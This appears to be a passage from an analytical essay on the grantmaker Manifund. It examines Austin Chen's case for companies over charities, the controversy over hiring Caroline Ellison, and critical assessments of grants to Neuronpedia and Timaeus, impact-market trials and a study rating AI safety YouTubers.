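The essay treats the choice between a company and a charity as a choice of incentives. A company gets paid only for things it can withhold from people who don't pay, so it is poorly suited to basic research, public advocacy or helping animals. A watchdog shouldn't take money from the AI labs it watches. Where customers can pay, though, a founder learns from their decisions within days whether a product is useful, while a charity may wait 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds. Companies can also sell shares and reinvest their revenue. Chen and Ellison expected AI safety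 funding to grow a hundredfold and didn't think the supply of trusted grantmakers could keep up. They acknowledged that many companies make money by harming people.

They also tried to quantify the tax advantage of charities. For a donor taxed at 37%, a deductible gift goes about 59% further, since 1/(1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59. They argued that becoming a company is worth "way more" if it adds a 10% chance of growing tenfold. On a simple reading, that chance raises the expected size by 90%, which is more than 59%, but not overwhelmingly more. The company's advantage disappears if the added chance is below about 6.5%, and the 10% was only an illustration.

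Ben Stewart, who works at the grantmaker Longview, agreed that founders should consider companies but thought the essay underplayed the drawbacks. He argued that extreme success usually takes obsession and that a founder can't be obsessed with both profit and impact. The most profitable choices will rarely be the most beneficial, he thought, partly because the people most in need often can't pay. He also thought it odd to turn away from charities just when charitable money was about to become plentiful.

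Chen answered that credit is better recorded in companies, because the founders end up with shares. The founder of a successful charity must go back to grantmakers and hope they agree that it succeeded. He wanted successful founders to have their own money to invest in the next generation, and said this was part of why Manifund runs regranting. His larger proposal was for big funders to judge results and pay prizes for good work already done, while many smaller investors took the early risks. This is close to the impact market Manifund began with.

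Stewart was not convinced that shares allocate credit well, and Chen's examples don't help much. Elon Musk and Jensen Huang are far richer than their employees, but their wealth doesn't measure how much good each person did. In another Manifund newsletter that summer, Chen wrote that he had raised $1.5 million for the first batch of startups at Surplus, his incubator, and that it was an excellent time to start a company. That advice has limits, since Coordinal became a company and still needed a grant from Coefficient Giving to continue.

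### Donors without names

Manifund has always been more open about the people who receive and recommend grants than about the people who pay for them. In the launch comments, Manifund said that the anonymous donor who paid for most of the 2023 programme had nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, while its own team chose those with $50,000. Readers could therefore look up every grant without knowing who had chosen the regrantors with the larger budgets.

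Chen regrets this kind of compromise, but admits that a charity is always tempted to do what people with money want. The donor might well have refused to give under a real name, and the programme would then have been much smaller. Giving up some openness to get the money is reasonable, but applicants with private circumstances might like to make the same trade, and Manifund sends them elsewhere.

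### Hiring Caroline Ellison

Ellison started a work trial at Manifund on 13 July 2026 and became a full-time employee on 10 August. She dealt with users and published essays as "Carol" until 11 September, when she and Chen announced who she was. Ellison had pleaded guilty to fraud over her role at FTX and Alameda, and had left prison the previous December. The FTX estate was suing Manifund at the time.

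Chen apologised for a "minor deception" but said he still endorsed it, because people often work under another name when their own is famous. Ellison said she hadn't wanted a public announcement in case she lost the job a month later. That explains the secrecy during her trial, but not during the month after she had accepted a permanent job. Chen usually argues that people should be able to see who is behind a decision and judge accordingly. Stewart and others didn't have that chance when they debated the July essay, and users with money on the site didn't know who was helping to run it.

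Chen gave several reasons for the hire. He had liked Ellison's writing and invited her to Manifest, a festival he helps run, where she asked him about a job. He felt indebted to the Future Fund for its early support. He believed in redemption, and noted that she had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her sentence. Manifund was also short of capable people, and she had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth five or six figures.

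The first replies were harsh. Cate Hall wrote that the hire showed "truly terrible judgment" and would damage other effective altruist organisations too. A commenter called Electrace pointed out that most of Chen's reasons were personal and that anyone in the job should be expected, at the least, to build a tool to catch errors. Electrace also asked whether Manifund had advertised the post or considered anyone else. Chen later clarified that his debt to the Future Fund explained only why he was willing to consider her. He said he hired her after an interview and a work trial, because of her skills and because Manifund was short of staff. That answers part of the objection, but a trial with one candidate doesn't show that she was the best person available.

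The most serious criticism came from Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs many of the movement's main conferences. Robinson had led another charity, Effective Ventures US, through the aftermath of FTX's collapse. He said he believed in second chances, but a community someone has harmed should not have to extend its trust so quickly. A recent conviction for financial fraud would rule a person out of a finance job at CEA, regardless of the effect on CEA's reputation. He also objected that Chen and Ellison had made the decision on their own when so many others would bear the consequences.

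This objection is hard for Chen to answer because he recommends deciding alone. His argument for doing so concerns small grants, where most of the loss from a mistake falls on the person who made it or on a donor who agreed to the risk. Here much of the harm fell on organisations that had no say. Chen had been impatient with such concerns in 2023, when people questioned a colleague's regranting budget. He said he was inclined to dismiss arguments about bad optics and asked them to judge the work. He made a similar request after hiring Ellison, pointing readers to Manifund's accounts, its code and her contributions to it. But Robinson's complaint was about trust, and people need to see more than good code before they trust someone with money.

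CEA said that for the foreseeable future it would not give Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at its events. Toon described this as a ban, which is stronger than what Robinson wrote. Chen called CEA's actions "entirely reasonable", apologised for making its work harder and said he hoped to regain its trust. He also stressed that Manifund did not speak for the rest of effective altruism.

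On 12 September, the day after the announcement, Chen wrote that it "might be lights out for Manifund". Toon called the fallout catastrophic, but named no donor who had left. The available figures suggest less damage. Manifund's regranting total rose by about $540,000 between July and late November, not far below the previous year's pace. Some of that increase came before the announcement, though, and regrantors may have been spending budgets that donors had already provided. The Lightcone Commons recommendation for Mox seems to have come from a single evaluator, so it is weak evidence of how donors in general reacted.

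Chen still feared that many people would refuse to work with Manifund even if it returned the whole FTX grant, and set up a poll to find out. He was open to one proposal for resolving the FTX claim if it let Manifund employ Ellison in a role the community accepted, but said this also depended on her plans.

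## What have these small grants achieved?

Chen's best-documented success is Neuronpedia, which began as a game. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had a working version online in July 2023. Players guessed what activated individual neurons in GPT-2 Small, a small language model. Lin hoped the guesses would help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

Chen gave Lin a $2,500 retroactive grant. Chen's comment on the Neuronpedia project page, now titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, is mostly about the software. Web apps were among the things he felt most confident judging, and he found this one polished, with "delightful animations". He liked that Lin had built it before asking for money. He thought three or four weeks of engineering at that quality would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000, so his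 grant was a fraction of that. He didn't know whether the game would catch on, and was even less sure whether it would help AI safety. He asked regrantors with technical expertise to comment.

His doubts about the game were justified. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's, but the game served only one part of one research question, as Lin wrote in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). In early 2024, with guidance from the researcher Joseph Bloom, Lin closed the game and turned the site into a platform for researchers. Bloom worked with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components that are easier to interpret than single neurons. Bloom's first upload added about 295,000 pages, each showing what one component responds to.

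By March 2025 the site held over 50 million explanations covering 11 models, and Lin had released its code. Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it. Its later funders include the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an OpenAI grant programme. Chen was right about Lin, although the idea he funded lasted less than a year. Around autumn 2025, he called the grant one of the "most prescient" he had made.

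### What the $2,500 changed

The difference the grant made is much harder to see. Lin had already built the demo. Soon after Chen's grant, Joel Becker congratulated Lin on winning a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. Lin replied that this reduced the amount he needed by $25,000, ten times what Chen had given. Nothing in their exchange suggests that Chen's grant influenced the Emergent Ventures one.

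By 9 February 2024 Lin had spent all his grants and was paying for the site himself, while working more than 70 hours a week. He asked Manifund's donors for $250,000 to run it for a year. He budgeted $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs, so Chen's $2,500 would have covered about two weeks of them. Lin's Manifund account shows no other project donation, so it seems that neither Chen nor any other regrantor paid for the research platform when it was short of money, though the Long-Term Future Fund did.

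This makes Manifund's account of Neuronpedia in *Why self-fund your regranting* misleading. It says Neuronpedia started as a $2,500 proposal, got the attention of regrantors and became important infrastructure. But the site existed before the proposal, and the attention brought in little money. Lin warmly thanked Chen and Rachel Weinberg for being his first donors, and early encouragement can matter to someone working alone, but he never said he would have stopped without it.

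A regrant from Marcus Abramovitch may have mattered more than Chen's. In the same month, he gave Bloom $25,000, which paid for six months of independent research. Bloom then helped Lin find a better use for Neuronpedia. Manifund lists the two grants together as one success, which is fair to the programme but makes Chen's part look larger than it was.

### The Timaeus estimate

Manifund's boldest claim about its results is about a grant Chen didn't make. In August 2023, four other regrantors (Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Weinberg and Abramovitch) gave about $143,000 to the founders of Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. It was the group's first research funding. In 2026, Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

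Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the first grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023:

$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

At 53 times its original value, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had regranted since it began. Manifund therefore argues that this one grant would more than pay back the whole programme.

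The post explicitly assumes that all the donations in a year can be treated as one funding round and that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year. The second assumption lets Manifund compare sums raised as if they were valuations. For example, if that share was 20%, the $599,700 raised in 2023 would value the whole group at about $3 million, and the $32 million raised in 2026 would value it at $160 million, or 53 times as much.

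But selling new shares also shrinks earlier investors' stakes, which the calculation leaves out. If Timaeus sold 20% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first donors would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake, and the multiple would fall to about 27.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is the base, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The table changes one assumption at a time.

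| Assumption | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's estimate | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133 | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 | $3.8 million |
| Only the $108 million base counts | 36 | $5.2 million |
| Early stakes shrink by 20% in each of three later rounds | 27 | $3.9 million |

To "pay back" the programme, Timaeus must deserve about 14% of the credit for the grant. Manifund assigned it 20% and called that conservative, because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The others came from the UK AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. Any share from 10% to 50% seems defensible, and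 that range alone puts the amount credited to Timaeus anywhere from $3.8 million to $19.1 million.

A more basic problem is that the estimate treats a grant as a valuation. An investor who buys shares for $32 million expects to sell them for more, whereas Coefficient Giving was paying for salaries and computing for work that Resolution has yet to do. The 2023 grant will look better if Resolution needs more computing and so receives more of the conditional money, and worse if it finds a way to do the same research for half the price. The estimate shows that the four regrantors found people whom a much larger funder later wanted to support, but it doesn't measure how much good their $143,000 did.

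The evidence that the money made a real difference is weaker. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, said it let the team start months earlier, and he was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support helped it win later grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 that autumn. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got that grant anyway, though he wasn't certain. In a note on the same review, Chen recalled that regrantors had hesitated over Timaeus because everyone thought it was obviously good and nobody knew whose budget should pay. If it was that obvious, somebody would probably have funded it before long.

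Manifund replies that a few months matter a lot, citing *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. But a three-month head start in 2023 would not necessarily last until then. Timaeus might have caught up after a later start, or something other than its starting date might have held it back later.

### Successes and poor fits

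Richardson's 2025 review is more useful than most such lists because it includes grants he thought were a bad use of regranting. His three favourites were Timaeus, Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. ChinaTalk had been running on $35,000 a year, and the regrantors gave it $37,000 in total. Its audience then roughly doubled, to 51,000 subscribers.

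The three poor fits were much larger:

| Recipient | Regrantor | Sum | Richardson's main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | a confidential benchmark that might speed up AI development |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks | $250,000 | Hendrycks runs the organisation |
| SaferAI | Adam Gleave | $100,000 | inexperienced leaders and fast growth |

Manifund's regrantors put $550,000 into Richardson's examples of what regranting shouldn't do, nearly three times the roughly $189,000 they put into his examples of what it should do.

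Chen added that these weren't necessarily bad grants, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money, but he objected that the recipients were already well known. He wanted regrants to resemble early investments in "undervalued people and projects", and these were more like giving more money to a company that had already raised plenty. He noticed that all three were large grants from one very busy regrantor to an established organisation, and gave reasons why each of those features could be fine.

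The poor fits in the review are grants that didn't suit regranting well, and it was too early to judge their results. Hendrycks objected to being included because AI Frontiers, the publication he had funded, was only two weeks old. Any programme that takes risks must have some grants that achieve nothing, but the review doesn't include one.

Manifund's 2026 appeal leaves out the poor fits. In it, Manifund argues that giving is "hits-based", so a few successes can prove the programme's value. Its staff asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank past regrants in hindsight, and included six of the top eight in the appeal. One was Becker's $7,200 regrant to Rob Long for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

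The argument from hits is partly right. Suppose a donor makes 30 grants of $3,000, and 29 achieve nothing. If the other one does $500,000 worth of good that would not otherwise have happened, the donor has spent $90,000 very well. But the whole case then depends on estimating how much that success was worth and how much of it the grant caused, and nobody has those numbers for Neuronpedia or Timaeus.

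A list of successes also doesn't show that the regrantors chose well. By mid-2026 they had funded 201 projects. If 3% of new AI safety projects became prominent no matter who backed them, a donor who picked 201 at random would expect about six to become prominent, enough for a list as long as Manifund's. To show skill, Manifund would have to compare all the grants, including Coordinal as well as Neuronpedia, with a baseline, such as similar proposals on its site that the regrantors turned down. An outsider could attempt this because Manifund's records are public.

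### Impact markets

The Timaeus estimate imagines what early donors might have earned. In an impact market, they would really be paid.

Suppose a founder needs $10,000. An investor provides it in return for half the credit for the project. A year later, a large funder decides the results are worth $60,000 and pays that amount, so the founder and the investor get $30,000 each. If the project fails, the funder pays nothing and the investor loses $10,000. The investor should therefore accept if the chance of success is better than one in three. The large funder doesn't have to predict anything, and investors who are good at predicting end up with more money to invest.

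After its first round for forecasting projects, Manifund tried the idea in several settings. Manifund (2024) describes three trials that ended in early 2024:

- **ACX Grants.** Scott Alexander and his judges gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and rejected applicants could then seek investors. Twelve of them reached their minimum, raising about $50,000 in all. Five funders agreed to consider paying for successful projects later.
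- **The Manifold Community Fund.** This paid $16,000 to 12 projects connected with the prediction market site, in three monthly rounds of evaluation.
- **A ChinaTalk essay contest.** Investors could bet on which essays would win a share of $6,000 in prizes. None did.

The ACX market suffered because Alexander had already funded most of the obviously good projects. So few investors turned up that Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave them $500 each to invest. They wrote thoughtful comments and mostly enjoyed it, but some disliked being asked to seek a profit from charity, and some found the system extremely confusing. The volunteers' scheme allocated about $17,000 from a single donor, perhaps a third of the market's money.

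The Community Fund produced the clearest negative result. Its best projects had received no money from investors in advance, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. Manifund became less excited about impact markets, as it had struggled to interest investors and had found no case in which the markets improved funding decisions.

In 2026 Chen accepted most of this. He had offered a session on impact markets at a conference attended by several of their early supporters, and nobody signed up. He now thinks small trials were the wrong test, because people with an investor's judgment are scarce and the system is too much trouble when only a few thousand dollars are at stake. He still considers impact markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale. He wants to publish calculations in imaginary dollars until donors trust the calculations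 enough to pay real money.

A market may need to be large before it works. But if so, the failure of the small trials doesn't count against the idea, and Chen has no cheap way to find out if he is wrong.

Another objection, from a reader on LessWrong, was that most of the work such a market paid for would have happened anyway. In the example above, the large funder pays $60,000 even if another donor would have funded the project without the investor. Replying in the discussion of his essay for Manifund, Chen addressed the reader's suggested remedies, such as limiting a market to graduates of one fellowship, but didn't answer the objection. He agreed that Manifund had never paid large rewards for finished work.

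### Measuring videos

Abramovitch and Chen tried to measure results more directly in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), which compared channels that explain AI safety. Abramovitch did most of the work. Chen wrote that he had wanted better estimates of the impact of the work Manifund funds.

Abramovitch started with the minutes people spent watching each channel. He used creators' own figures where they sent them, and otherwise multiplied views by video length and assumed that people watched 33% of each video. He then multiplied the minutes by three weights:

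- **Audience** is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world and higher for people with more influence or relevant talent.
- **Fidelity** compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1, depending on how far the donor agrees with the message.

Dividing the result by the cost, including unpaid time, gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Good channels scored about 150 to 300. Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent on a Super Bowl advert would buy about 24, and that a dollar spent paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes, before adjusting for quality.

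The forum version, subtitled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, drew 59 comments, several from people it ranked. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and TikTok clips, showed that the study had undercounted his TikTok minutes about tenfold. Using the correct number and Abramovitch's estimate of Trazzi's costs, he calculated 160 raw minutes per dollar instead of 18. Miles found that the study had omitted his popular appearances on another channel, and he believed it had overstated his funding. He calculated that it had underrated him by a factor of at least 12. Chen replied that the higher cost was meant to include what Miles could have earned elsewhere.

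The weights made just as much difference. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a total weight of 0.1, while Trazzi proposed 1.0. At 160 minutes per dollar, a weight of 0.1 makes the clips worse than a Super Bowl advert, while 1.0 puts them among the good channels. Trazzi had an obvious interest in the higher number, but Abramovitch's weights weren't neutral either. He had raised the weight for Miles's audience after asking about 50 people, most of whom he found at Mox and a regular social event, to name AI safety YouTubers. This sample represented people already close to AI safety, so it was a poor way to learn whom a channel might still persuade.

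Other critics questioned whether to count minutes watched at all. Michael Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute matters much less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first by a wide margin. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute video. Trazzi pointed to a small channel, Siliconversations, where a video with about 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails to politicians, more than a collaboration with a much larger channel had produced. Emails are also an intermediate step, but they are closer to the final goal than minutes watched.

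Chen said it was good to have "some made-up numbers" and that he trusted the rankings more than the absolute values. The corrections changed the rankings too, though the errors might never have been found if he and Abramovitch had kept the spreadsheet private. He also wished they had first asked grantmakers what they would pay for one adjusted minute, since without a price the unit can't be compared with research or policy work.

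One commenter noted that a study of this kind of funding would also have to count channels that collapsed or never found viewers. Leaving them out matters most when judging grants to new creators. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* offered 20 new creators a paid three-month programme, citing about 120 viewer-minutes for every dollar spent on AI safety videos. Such averages exclude failed channels, and some of the 20 creators' channels would presumably have been among them.
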